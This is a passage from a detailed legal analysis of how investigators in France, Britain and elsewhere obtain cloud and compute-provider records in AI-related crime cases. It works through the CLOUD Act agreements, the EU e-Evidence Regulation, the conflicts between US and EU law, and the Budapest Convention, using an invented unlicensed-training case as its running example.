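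The argument for involving a judge is weakest for the customer's name and payment details. American prosecutors can subpoena these in their own cases without a judge, so requiring one for a foreign request gives the customer a protection he would not have in an American case. The justification must be that American officials know less about a foreign prosecutor's motives than about an American prosecutor's, which is a much stronger reason for requests from some governments than for those from France.

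## Orders sent straight to the provider under US agreements

A foreign authority can skip most of the steps in an MLA request if it can send its order directly to the American company. The CLOUD Act allows this for countries that have signed an executive agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but France does not, so the investigator in Paris cannot use this route. This section therefore follows a detective in London.

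### What American authorities can demand

The better-known half of the CLOUD Act concerns American investigators. A dispute over e-mails Microsoft stored in Dublin was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act. Investigators then obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Court declared the dispute moot in April 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The rule requires a provider to preserve and disclose customer records as well as messages, including those stored abroad. In the invented case, American prosecutors investigating chip smuggling could therefore order the US provider to produce logs from its machines in Malaysia without asking Malaysia. Under Justice Department policy, as Downing described it, they would first need internal approval because the evidence is in another country.

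A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow such an order if obeying it would break a foreign law. The CLOUD Act gives the provider a specific right to do so only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and the foreign country has an executive agreement with the United States. A provider could use this right if the order conflicted with British law. If the conflict were with French or Malaysian law, it would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine of respect for other states' interests that courts and commentators often call vague.

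This half of the act is unpopular abroad. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American diplomats to answer foreign objections to it, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend it* (2026). EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) says his memo mentioned a French security certificate for cloud services, a proposed EU law and debates in Malaysia. Rubio argued that governments were using concerns about the act to justify policies that could shut American companies out of public contracts.

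### Whether renting out chips is covered

Both halves of the act build on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which applies to companies that carry messages and to any "remote computing service". *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text on govinfo, defines a remote computing service as providing computer storage or processing services to the public over an electronic communications system. Renting out chips over the internet fits the words "processing services" well.

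The words "to the public" are open to some dispute. A cloud provider that accepts any customer with a credit card clearly serves the public, but a company that builds one data centre for one AI developer under a ten-year contract might argue that it does not. A landlord who supplies only floor space and electricity for a customer's own machines is not processing any data.

The act's ban on disclosing content would not apply to a company outside the act, although the company's contract with the customer would probably still forbid disclosure. The company would also have no duty to preserve logs under section 2703(f). American prosecutors could still subpoena its records, as they can any other company's.

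The ban protects the contents of "communications", which may not seem to include model weights, but it also covers material that a service creates by processing what a customer has sent it. A file of weights produced from a developer's uploaded training data arguably fits that description. Richard Salgado, who directed Google's work with law enforcement for 13 years, told a House subcommittee that breaking the American rules on disclosure can be a felony (*Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, 2025), so a cautious provider would treat the weights as content.

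### How a British order reaches an American provider

The United States and the United Kingdom signed their agreement on 3 October 2019 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, 2019), and it took effect three years later. Suppose the British ban on AI models that generate abuse images is in force, and a London firm has tuned such a model on machines rented from an American cloud provider. A detective investigating the firm wants the logs and the model itself.

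1. He chooses a British power. To obtain content for use at trial, he applies to a judge for an overseas production order, under an act that Parliament passed in 2019 for this purpose. The agreement also covers British requests for communications data, which may suit some of the logs better.
2. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years under the law of the country that issues the order. The British offence carries five.
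3. The order must name a specific person, account or other identifier and rest on credible facts, and a judge or another independent authority must be able to review it. A demand for the names of everyone who rented more than 1,000 chips in May would fail.
4. An office in the British government checks that the order meets the agreement's terms and certifies this to the provider.
5. The provider sends the data to Britain. The 2019 act normally allows it seven days.

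No American judge or official has to approve the order, and the detective does not need to show probable cause. British law instead requires the measure to be necessary and proportionate (Deedman and Propp, 2025, *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*).

In AI cases, the absence of a dual criminality requirement may matter even more than speed, because only the issuing country's law applies under the agreement. If a man tuned an abuse-image model only on ordinary photographs, investigators might be unable to get an American warrant for his files because US law has no matching offence. A direct order would not require one. If Britain made unlicensed training a crime with a three-year maximum, its police could order an American cloud provider to produce the developer's own training records, which the French investigator cannot get through MLA.

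The CLOUD Act bars foreign governments from using these orders to infringe freedom of speech, so they should not be able to use one to enforce a law that punishes developers because their model criticised the government.

If the provider thinks the order breaks the agreement, it first raises the objection with the British office that certified the order. If that fails, the provider can take the objection to the US Justice Department, and the two governments discuss it. The United States can then declare that the agreement does not apply to that order. US law would again bar the provider from disclosing content, and the detective would have to use mutual legal assistance (MLA).

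A provider may also not respond. Downing stressed that the agreements create no new duty for companies to comply and do not oblige either government to make them comply. Any duty comes from the law of the country that issued the order. A large cloud provider with offices and customers in Britain has good reason to obey a British judge, much more than a small American company that rents out chips and has no assets there.

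Deedman and Propp report that some British providers hesitated to answer American requests because of data protection law, and that these providers said privately that a clear legal duty would make compliance easier to justify. Providers in both countries have asked for more information than a domestic order normally contains.

### When the suspect is a US company

A British order may not intentionally target a US person or anyone located in the United States. Section 2523 of title 18 of the US Code defines "US person" to include any corporation "incorporated in the United States". British police therefore cannot use the agreement to target an American AI developer, even if the developer broke British law and rented its machines from a cloud provider that regularly complies with British orders.

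A company formed in the US counts as a US person, whoever owns it. A man in London can set up a Delaware company, open a cloud account in its name and train an illegal model. The account then belongs to a US person. A detective could argue that the real target is the man. That might work if the man also had his own login, but an order for the company's whole account looks very much like targeting the company.

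The detective can target the British subsidiary of an American developer, because the subsidiary is a British company. But the CLOUD Act forbids targeting a foreigner to obtain information about a US person, so he could not use the subsidiary's account to reach its parent's.

The detective may not know at first who the customer is. The ban covers only intentional targeting, but Britain must have procedures to avoid it, so he has to make a real effort to find out. The agreement similarly bars American orders from targeting people or companies located in the United Kingdom. A prosecutor in California who suspects a London developer of using smuggled chips would need mutual legal assistance (MLA) to get records from a British cloud provider.

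The French investigator cannot have the British detective send an order for her, because the CLOUD Act bars a partner state from issuing one at a third government's request or to pass the results to that government. If Britain had its own case against the same developer, it could obtain the records for that case and then discuss with France what British law allows it to share.

### How much the agreements are used

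Britain had sent more than 7,000 requests by July 2023, according to Downing. Deedman and Propp, citing the Justice Department, put the total at 20,104 for the first two years, to October 2024, or about 840 a month. American authorities sent far fewer, mainly because most of the large providers are American.

The agreement has produced results in serious cases. In one investigation Downing mentioned, data from American providers helped British authorities seize more than two tons of cocaine and arrest three suspects.

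These figures are weaker evidence about how well the agreement works for trials. Less than 1 percent of the British requests, or about 200 at most in two years, were overseas production orders. Britain mostly used interception warrants, which also reach stored messages, and British courts can hear the resulting material only in exceptional circumstances. Such material works well for finding a drug shipment, but a prosecutor who has to prove how many chips a company rented needs records that a jury can see. Deedman and Propp say that Britain expected production orders to increase a great deal as police and judges got used to them.

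Australia signed its agreement in December 2021, and it took effect in 2024. Salgado found from American companies' public reports that it was used much less, and in June 2025 he thought it was not yet fully working. The same CLOUD Act conditions apply, including the ban on targeting US companies.

Only Britain and Australia had CLOUD Act agreements with the United States as of March 2026, according to *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026). In 2023 Downing spoke of new negotiations with Canada and the European Union and of active conversations with several other countries. Daskal, a lawyer who has held senior security posts at the White House and the Justice Department, described the Canadian and EU talks as stalled.

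Part of the delay comes from the conditions an agreement must meet. The attorney general must certify that the partner's law protects privacy and civil liberties, and must review that finding every five years. Britain began preparing its legislation in 2013, nine years before its agreement took effect. Deedman and Propp report that some observers have suggested simpler, narrower agreements. An agreement limited to identity records and logs would be enough for many AI cases.

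### What a provider may hand over voluntarily

The French investigator may not need an agreement for those records. Section 2702 of title 18, reproduced in Civic Source's *18 U.S.C. § 2702*, limits when a provider may disclose content to anyone. For other customer records, it only bars disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the statute defines elsewhere as an American federal, state or local body. That definition doesn't cover the French police, so an American cloud provider may give them a customer's name, invoices and usage logs, although the FBI would need a subpoena or a court order for the same records.

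The ban on giving records to a "governmental entity" does not seem to cover foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service still read it that way a month after the CLOUD Act passed in 2018, and the definition of "governmental entity" had not changed. A careful company lawyer might hesitate because Congress added a clause that year expressly permitting providers to give records to a foreign government under an executive agreement. That clause seems unnecessary if providers could already do so without an agreement, so the lawyer might take it as a hint that they could not.

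The options depend on the kind of record, on the investigator's country and on the suspect.

| Records | French investigator | British investigator, suspect is not a US person | British investigator, suspect is a US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, invoices, usage logs | Voluntary request or MLA | Direct order or voluntary request | Voluntary request or MLA |
| Code, training data, weights | MLA, with a US warrant | Direct order | MLA, with a US warrant |

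The last column shows a useful gap in the protection of American companies. The ban on targeting them applies only to orders under an agreement. Section 2702 does not distinguish between American and foreign customers, so a provider may volunteer a Delaware company's invoices to the police in London or Paris.

Providers differ on whether they will disclose data voluntarily. Google has long said that it may voluntarily answer valid legal process from foreign authorities if the request also meets international norms, American law and its own policies. Amazon has said that it discloses customer information to governments only when a valid and binding order requires it. The same French request for an invoice could therefore succeed at Google and fail at Amazon.

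Companies can refuse a voluntary request without penalty, and they have several reasons to do so. A contract may promise the customer confidentiality, and European data protection law may apply if the records identify people in the EU. A small provider may have no way to check that an e-mail comes from the French police.

A voluntary request does not stop the provider from telling its customer, so the investigator should have the logs preserved before she asks for them. A French judge's order for the records shows that someone independent has looked at the case, even if the order does not bind an American company.

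Consent can sometimes replace an order. Section 2702 lets a provider disclose records with the customer's consent, and content with the consent of the subscriber to a remote computing service. If an American company owns the chips that the Singapore reseller uses, the reseller may well be that company's subscriber. A reseller willing to help could then let the company hand over its logs. It is less clear whether the reseller could also consent to the disclosure of files that belong to its own customer.

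### Asking the customer first

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) advises American prosecutors to ask a business for its data before they ask its cloud provider. If prosecutors want the e-mails of three university employees, for example, the university's lawyers can find the messages faster than the provider can, and can object to handing over privileged material. Prosecutors also avoid collecting the data of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the case.

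Contacting the customer first makes no sense when the customer is the suspect, because a developer who learns that prosecutors want its training logs can delete whatever it controls. The guidance therefore makes an exception for a business that is mainly devoted to crime or seems unwilling to comply. It also suggests having the provider preserve the data under section 2703(f) before anyone contacts the business.

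AI companies may often fall between the two cases. If one team at a large, lawful developer secretly trains a model for a foreign army, the company as a whole is not criminal, and its general counsel might be a good source unless management knew about the project. The guidance suggests looking for a trustworthy contact at the parent company. In the invented case, a prosecutor might approach the Singapore reseller before the chips' owner if there were good reason to think the reseller was honest.

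The policy concerns data that a business stores in the cloud, such as e-mail, so it is also a poor fit for the invoices and usage logs that matter most in a case about the size of a training run. The cloud provider is the natural source for those records, since the customer could have altered its copies.

### The dispute over Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's cloud backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even under a court order. British law allows the home secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which can require the company to maintain the ability to remove encryption. After receiving one, Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025.

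Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported a new order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the British tribunal that hears such cases, record that Apple's first claim ended after circumstances changed and that the company brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, whose existence ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. Martin (2026) notes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

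American critics argue that the notice would make the data readable, and the executive agreement would then let Apple send it to Britain without breaking American law. Salgado warned that any other government with an agreement could order Apple to hand over the same readable backups. He also thought the ban on targeting Americans offered little reassurance, because weaker encryption exposes everyone's data to hackers.

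The Justice Department answers, as Deedman and Propp report, that the notice takes its force from British law alone. Under the CLOUD Act, the terms of an agreement may not create a duty to be able to decrypt data, and the British agreement creates none. This reading of the statute is sound, but it does not fully answer the critics, because a notice is more useful to Britain when American companies are free to hand over the data it makes readable. The British government replies that judges can already authorise police to enter a criminal's home, and that online data should be no different.

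Encryption matters little for most of the records in an AI case, because a provider writes its own invoices and logs and can read them. The dispute would matter for model weights that a developer had encrypted with its own keys. If Britain could make a cloud provider build a way to unlock those weights, a thief could also use it to steal the model.

The larger danger for investigators is that Britain could lose its agreement over the dispute. Members of both parties in Congress have called on the US government to review or renegotiate it. *The Global Trust in American Online Services Act* (2025), a summary of a reform bill from Senator Wyden's office, objects more broadly that the agreements let foreign governments bypass the American legal system. Salgado would keep the agreements but have foreign governments send the US government a copy of each order. The US government could then have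 a short period to object in certain cases. If that period were ten days, as in a similar EU procedure, the detective would still get his records months sooner than through MLA.

Daskal proposes three changes to the law. The first would turn the policy of asking the business customer first into a legal rule. This would reassure foreign companies that store their data with American clouds, but the rule would need to keep the exception for customers who are suspects, because a prosecutor who had to prove that a developer was criminal before going to its provider might need the provider's logs to prove it.

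Another change would forbid using executive agreements to support foreign decryption demands. This would not hinder investigators who want invoices and usage logs, and it might reduce opposition in Congress.

Daskal also proposes that Congress encourage new agreements and expressly allow them with bodies such as the EU. The current text refers only to a "foreign government", which the EU is not. This is the change that could help the investigator in Paris, but not quickly. A new agreement cannot take effect until at least 180 days after the attorney general notifies Congress, which can block it during that time.

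## EU production orders and their conflict with US law

France has no CLOUD Act agreement, but since 18 August 2026 the investigator in Paris has had another way to reach a provider directly. Regulation 2023/1543, the e-Evidence Regulation, lets a judge or prosecutor in one EU member state order a provider in another to hand over stored data, wherever the provider keeps it. All member states except Denmark take part. The provider normally has ten days to comply with the order, called a European Production Order. A European Investigation Order can take up to 120 days, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*, and MLA usually takes much longer.

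The regulation also reaches many American companies. Under a companion law, Directive 2023/1544, a provider that serves customers in the EU must name an office or legal representative there to receive orders, and must give it the authority and resources to comply (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). If the US provider in the invented case has named its Irish subsidiary, the investigator can send an order to Dublin for records about machines in Malaysia. If it has named a French subsidiary, she uses an ordinary French order instead.

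The reseller in Singapore is harder to reach. The European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023) applies to a company with no office in the EU only if the company has a significant number of users there or aims its business at a member state. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open the regulation), prices in euros could count as evidence that it does aim its business at a member state. One French customer and a website that people in France can open would not be enough.

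### What an investigator can order

A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber data, but only a judge can approve one for usage logs or content. The adopted articles, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, also allow police to prepare an order for the judge or prosecutor to approve. In an emergency, police may send an order for subscriber data before it is approved, but they must seek approval within 48 hours. If they do not get it, they must withdraw the order and either delete the data or restrict how it is used.

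The kind of data also determines which crimes qualify. Authorities can order subscriber data in any criminal investigation, but they can order usage logs or content only for an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing country. Terrorism offences are exempt from that minimum, as are card fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse offences committed at least partly through a computer system. A German prosecutor could therefore demand the logs of a man who kept real child abuse images on rented machines to train a model, whatever the maximum sentence for his offence.

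If the French training offence carried a maximum sentence of two years, the investigator could not order the logs. She could still order subscriber data, which the regulation defines to include "billing and payment data" and the type and duration of the service. The invoice for 4,096 chips seems to count as subscriber data, as it arguably does under the Budapest Convention. A bill that lists when each machine started and stopped is closer to traffic data, which includes the date, time and duration of use. Even with a more serious offence, she might order the total bill and the logs separately, so that a dispute about the logs does not delay the bill.

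A regulator that can only impose a fine cannot use the regulation, just as it cannot use an MLAT. The regulation also excludes financial services, so if the bank records behind the $7.4 million payment are in another member state, she would need a European Investigation Order to get them.

An order covers only data that exist when the provider receives the order, and under the recitals the offence must already have taken place. At 40 percent utilisation, the three clusters in the invented case would together pass 10^25 operations on day 24 of 30, so the offence would not be complete until then. If the investigator got a tip on day 10, she would have to wait two weeks to issue a production order, unless France also punished attempts. The same condition would apply to her preservation orders.

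### Deadlines, refusals and fines

The ten-day limit falls to eight hours in an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. An AI case would qualify if police believed a customer was about to use a model to attack a power grid, but unlicensed training alone would not. If an order contains an obvious error or too little information, the provider can ask for a correction. The investigator must reply within five days, and the provider's deadline does not apply until she does.

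When the issuing authority orders only subscriber data, it does not have to notify the host state, the country where the provider's office or representative is. For usage logs and content, it must normally send the host state's authorities a copy of the order when it sends the order to the provider. The host state then has ten days to object, and the provider must wait until the host state clears the order or the ten days run out. The host state can refuse the order if legal privilege or press-freedom rules protect the data, if the order would mean trying someone twice for the same crime, if it would clearly breach a fundamental right, or if the conduct is not a crime in the host state.

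That last ground is the dual criminality condition, but it may not come up in the invented case. The investigator does not have to notify the host state if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the offence took place in France and that the person whose data she wants resides there. A French developer whose engineers started the run from Paris would presumably meet both conditions. Ireland would then not be notified, so its authorities would not consider whether unlicensed training is a crime there.

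If the account belonged to a shell company in Luxembourg, the host state would receive a copy of the order and could refuse it. However, it could not refuse for lack of dual criminality if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years and fell into one of the broad categories in an annex to the regulation. One of these is computer-related crime, which usually means offences such as hacking, but a French prosecutor might try to apply it to unlicensed training.

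If a provider does not comply and gives no acceptable reason, the investigator can ask the host state to enforce the order. The host state's authorities have five working days to decide whether to recognise the order, and they can fine a provider that still refuses. Member states must allow fines of up to 2 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. For a chip-rental company with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine would be €10 million, more than the customer paid for the 30 days.

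### Whether the regulation covers chip rental

A company that only rents out chips could object to enforcement by arguing that, although it processes data, storage is not "a defining component" of its service. It might make the same argument against a preservation order.

Training a model is certainly processing, which the recitals describe as using computer processing power to create or alter data. They also mention cloud hosting as a covered service. It is less clear whether storage is a "defining component" of the service, which the recitals explain as an essential part of it. Legal advice and accounting over the internet are among their examples of services that fail this test. Customers of those services pay for someone's expertise, and any storage is incidental.

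A long training run needs storage because the software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model so that the run can resume after a failure. If the customer keeps these copies and its training data on disks that come with the provider's machines, storage looks essential to the service. An order should then succeed even if the provider advertises only chips.

Some customers read their data from storage elsewhere and send every saved copy back there, so the provider's own disks hold little more than temporary files. The provider can then argue that it sells only processing. It has the better argument, because the storage condition is in the article itself and clearly applies to processing services too. The recitals support the opposite reading, since they say the definition is in line with the Budapest Convention, which has no such condition. A landlord who supplies only a building and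 electricity for the customer's own machines is even further from the definition.

No court appears to have decided the point. The investigator can improve her chances by checking whether the customer rented disk space and, if so, stating it in the order. If she has real doubts, she could also seek a European Investigation Order, which is slower but not limited to particular kinds of company.

### Whether to ask the cloud provider or its customer

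The regulation borrows two roles from data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An order should normally go to a service provider that acts as controller. The cloud provider is the controller of its own invoices and logs. When a business keeps files on rented machines, the business is usually the controller of those files and the cloud provider is only a processor.

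The investigator may go straight to the processor if she cannot identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the controller might harm the investigation. One example in the recitals is a controller who is a suspect, so in the invented case she can order the developer's training records from the cloud provider. If the suspect were one engineer at a large and otherwise honest company, she would find this harder to justify and might have to ask the company first.

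After handing over the data, a processor must inform the controller, even if the controller is the suspect, unless the investigator has asked it not to. The investigator must include that request in the order and give a short reason.

The roles of controller and processor suit e-mails and customer lists better than model weights. Weights may contain no personal data, and the regulation does not specify who the controller is when they don't.

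### The first months

The regulation applies directly, but the directive depends on national laws, and most countries missed the deadline of 18 February 2026. On 27 March the Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states. France, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among them, according to Emerging Europe's *The EU’s E-Evidence framework*. By 24 July, 11 member states had adopted the necessary laws, ComplexDiscovery reported on the day the regulation began to apply.

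Ireland was one of the 11, and it matters more than most because many large foreign technology companies have their European offices there. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (Atlantic Council, August 2026) notes that Ireland enacted its law on 15 July and appointed Helen Martin as the first director of criminal justice international cooperation. Her office must make sure that providers comply. Ireland's justice minister expected more than 600 providers to name an address there and to receive hundreds of thousands of production orders a year, far more than Britain sends under its agreement with the United States.

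Morgan, Guard and Rexin explain in *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?* that, for now, investigators can send orders only to addresses in countries that have put the directive into national law. This could change the ranking of the three providers in the invented case. If the EU provider were Dutch, its records might be harder to get than those of the American provider with an office in Dublin. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Dutch arrangements on the first day.

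Authorities and providers are supposed to exchange orders and data through a secure network that links national computer systems. EuroISPA, which represents European internet providers, complained on 29 June that the network was not ready and that providers would need at least 18 months to connect after receiving confirmed specifications. It asked for a grace period, but providers' duties began on schedule. Until the network works, authorities have to use other secure channels, so providers must be able to tell real orders from forged ones.

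Even the finished network will carry only files of up to 25 megabytes, which is enough for invoices and many logs. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, or 32,000 times the limit. A provider would have to deliver it another way, and the technical rules then require at least one cryptographic fingerprint of the data so the recipient can check that nothing has changed.

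Morrison Foerster's *How to Prepare for an EU Law Enforcement Request* (2026) reported on 25 September that EU authorities had begun issuing the new orders, and Morgan and colleagues also see signs of this. There seem to be no published rulings on a disputed order yet. The Commission's first annual report, which will include official figures, is not due until June 2028.

Prosecutors who are unsure how to use an order can ask Eurojust, which has set up a hub that advises on whether a request is feasible and helps draft it. In an AI case, they might ask the hub early whether the regulation covers the provider.

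### The provider's lost check on proportionality

Before the regulation, many providers answered foreign requests voluntarily and could refuse any they thought excessive. *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes the regulation as formalising this cooperation.

Providers have now lost most of that freedom. An order must be necessary and proportionate, but the provider's copy omits the investigator's reasons for thinking so and any summary of the case. The provider can warn that an order may interfere with legal privilege or press freedom. At the enforcement stage, the host state's authorities can refuse an order that would clearly breach a fundamental right, but the provider cannot raise that objection itself. The Commission's original 2018 proposal would have let providers object to orders that clearly violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental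 Rights.

Critics of that proposal complained that it gave companies a protective role that belongs to states, and this is also the best reply to the present objection. A cloud provider knows little about the case and has its own interests, such as keeping a good customer or avoiding a fine. Giving it the full facts could expose witnesses. A judge or prosecutor has already assessed the order, and the person whose data the provider hands over can challenge it later in the issuing country's courts.

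The reply is convincing for the invoices of a company that rents 4,096 chips, but weaker for the files of a small group that a government dislikes. If the group is in the same country as the investigator, the host state may never hear about the order, and the provider cannot judge whether it is fair. The only check before the data leave is then a judge in the country that issued the order. *Navigating Toward an EU-U.S. Agreement on Electronic Evidence* (Propp, 2023) notes that some European courts have hesitated to extradite suspects to Poland because they doubted the independence of the authority asking. A government with compliant judges could use these orders against its critics at home, and the exception for local suspects would keep other member states from noticing.

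### What each side's law forbids

Without an executive agreement between the EU and the United States, an American provider may receive an EU order for content that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose. Both the order and the ban apply regardless of where the data are stored.

In the other direction, Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company hand over personal data in response to a foreign court's order only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, or the company has another lawful ground for the transfer. France has its own blocking law, which featured in the OVHcloud dispute.

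The EU and US bans on disclosure affect different records in an AI case. An American prosecutor who orders a European provider to name the engineers behind an account is asking for personal data, so Article 48 of the GDPR applies. It may not apply to readings of chip use or the total number of machines, which may contain no personal data. An American provider can give a French investigator the engineers' names, but US law probably bars it from giving her the model.

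### The Article 17 review

Article 17 of the e-Evidence Regulation sets out the procedure for orders that conflict with the law of a non-EU country. If the investigator in Paris ordered the model weights from the American provider, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The provider has ten days to object. It must explain which US law forbids disclosure and why that law applies. It may not rely only on the fact that the data are abroad, or that US law has no similar kind of order.
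2. The investigator reconsiders. If she wants to keep the order, she must ask a French court to review it, and the provider does not have to hand over the data in the meantime.
3. The court decides whether US law really applies and forbids disclosure in this case. If it does not, the order stands.
4. If there is a conflict, the court weighs several factors. It must give particular weight to the interest that US law protects and to how closely the case is connected with each country. It also considers the provider's ties to the United States, the seriousness of the crime, the need for speed and the penalties that the provider might face.
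5. The court upholds the order or lifts it. It may ask the American authorities for information first, and should do so if the conflict involves fundamental rights or national security.

In the invented case, most of the connections are with France, because the suspect is a French company accused of breaking a French law. The United States might argue that the weights of an advanced model are a matter of national security. A French court could well uphold the order anyway, and the provider would then have to break either American or French law.

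The main reason to doubt the procedure is that a French judgment cannot lift an American ban. The DFRLab paper draws on a May 2026 workshop of officials, academics, companies and campaigners, most of whom thought the mechanism was "more bark than bite". They objected that the factors leave the court wide discretion and that no case law shows how to balance them. American courts use a similarly open test when a US order conflicts with foreign law.

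Microsoft supported the paper financially, and its representatives took part in the project's workshops. The company has an interest in an agreement that would free it from such conflicts, but the regulation's text supports the criticism. The regulation also sets no deadline for the court's decision, so an order with a ten-day limit could take months. The provider must preserve the data, as far as possible, until the matter is settled.

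The paper predicts that providers caught in such a conflict will fall back on mutual legal assistance. That would work for the theft of trade secrets but not for unlicensed training, because an American judge could not issue a search warrant for it. In an unlicensed training case, an EU order is therefore the French investigator's only way to compel the American provider to hand over content, and that order conflicts with US law.

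### Negotiations between the EU and the United States

An EU-US agreement could remove the conflict by lifting the American ban for qualifying EU orders and giving American orders the treaty basis that Article 48 requires. Negotiations began in September 2019, stopped after about two years while the EU finished its own law, and resumed in March 2023.

The United States wants the agreement to be a framework followed by separate deals with member states, while the EU wants one agreement covering all of them. They had a similar dispute over their earlier mutual legal assistance agreement and settled it by adding an instrument for each member state. Propp notes that this delayed the agreement by five years.

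The American condition that a partner must respect the rule of law is also awkward, because the EU would not want the United States to approve most member states and reject Hungary. Propp suggests that American officials could assess the EU's shared legal standards generously, or that the United States could be given a right to refuse individual orders on human rights grounds.

The US government would also have less reason to sign an EU agreement if it barred US orders from targeting anyone in the EU, as the UK agreement does for people in the United Kingdom. American prosecutors would gain little from such an agreement.

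Workshop participants told DFRLab that the talks had been well advanced before the change of administration in 2025 but were now frozen. They blamed politics more than law, especially American demands in early 2026 to acquire or control Greenland. A late-June meeting of EU and American justice ministers disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. The paper recommends that technical talks continue anyway, so that an agreement is ready if relations improve.

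The US has not visibly softened its position since. In a November memo, Secretary of State Rubio gave diplomats until 19 December to raise the CLOUD Act with foreign governments, EconoTimes reports.

### Which AI records are affected

The conflict between EU production orders and US law concerns content. US law seems to allow an American provider to disclose its other customer records, so the provider can comply with an EU order for those records without breaking US law.

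| Records held by an American provider | Offence needed for an EU order | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, total bill | Any crime | Allows disclosure |
| Usage logs | Usually a maximum of at least three years | Allows disclosure |
| Code, training data, weights, logs in the customer's own storage | Usually a maximum of at least three years | Probably forbids disclosure |

Without the regulation, the investigator could only ask the American provider to hand over its invoices and logs voluntarily, or wait for mutual legal assistance. A company like Amazon, which insists on a binding order, would now receive one.

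Without the Singapore reseller's records, she could use the American and EU providers' records to show that the French threshold was met if utilisation was 50 percent, but not if it was 40 percent. The developer's training records could show which figure is right, but they count as content, so the American provider probably could not hand them over.

The EU provider could disclose content, as long as it does no business that brings it under American law. If all three clusters were training one model together, the developer's files on the European machines may well include measurements for the whole run. The investigator should therefore ask the EU provider for content as well as logs.

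## Multilateral cybercrime treaties and the countries outside them

EU production orders cannot reach a compute provider that does little business in Europe, and the reseller in Singapore may be one. The investigator then needs help from the state where the provider operates. Bilateral treaties oblige some states to help, but no country has such a treaty with every other country. Two cybercrime treaties are meant to fill the gaps by binding many countries at once. The Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004. The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and is not in force yet.

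### What the Budapest Convention covers

Countries that join the Budapest Convention must make hacking, computer fraud and several other acts crimes. Its rules on evidence cover far more offences, because the Council of Europe text applies them to "the collection of evidence in electronic form of a criminal offence". The offence need not involve a computer or carry any minimum sentence, so the rules cover a chip smuggler's electronic invoices and would cover the logs in the invented French case. The main exception is live interception of content, which members have to allow only for serious offences.

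If two members have no MLAT with each other, the convention serves as one. The requested state can refuse if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Conditions in its own law, such as dual criminality, also apply. The convention sets no deadline and calls for an "expedited" response only when the data are especially likely to disappear.

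Article 32 lets the investigator open data stored in another member state without that state's help if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data freely agrees. If a director of the French developer agreed, he could log in at a police station in Paris and let officers copy files from a server in Germany. Malaysia is not a member, so the article does not permit this for data stored there.

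Article 18 also lets a member order a foreign provider to hand over subscriber information if the provider offers its services in the member's territory. France could send such an order to the Singapore reseller if it sells to French customers, but the convention does not oblige Singapore to enforce the order.

### The Second Additional Protocol

In 2022 the Council of Europe opened a second protocol to the convention for signature. The protocol adds faster procedures, some with deadlines. The table summarises the four most relevant articles, based on the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022).

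| Article | What it provides | Time limit | How a state can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Orders for subscriber information, sent straight to a foreign provider | 30 days, or longer if the order says so | Opt out entirely, or exclude certain access numbers; require independent supervision of the order; require a copy |
| 8 | Orders for subscriber information and traffic data, which the provider's state enforces | 45 days to serve the provider, then 20 days for subscriber information or 45 for traffic data | Opt out for traffic data; require more supporting information; accept requests only from a central authority |
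| 9 | Any stored data in an emergency, through the 24/7 contact points | None in days | Decline requests for subscriber information alone; require a formal request afterwards |
| 10 | MLA in an emergency | None in days | No opt-out |

Under Article 7, the French investigator could order a foreign provider to name its customer and, arguably, to produce the invoice for 4,096 chips, since the Protocol uses the convention's broad definition of subscriber information. If the provider's state has asked for copies of such orders, it can block the disclosure on the same grounds it could use to refuse an MLA request. If the provider refuses or does not reply, France cannot fine it, and the investigator has to use Article 8 or another form of MLA.

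Article 8 is slower, but it lets her compel the provider by sending her order to the provider's state, which makes it binding. If serving the order and producing the data each took the full time allowed, subscriber information would be due within 65 days and traffic data within 90, compared with the ten months that an American review found for MLA in 2013. In the earlier example, where the log was preserved until day 220, a request that arrived by day 130 would still be in time. But the 45 days for serving the provider begin only when its state has all the required information, and the state need only make "reasonable efforts" to meet that target.

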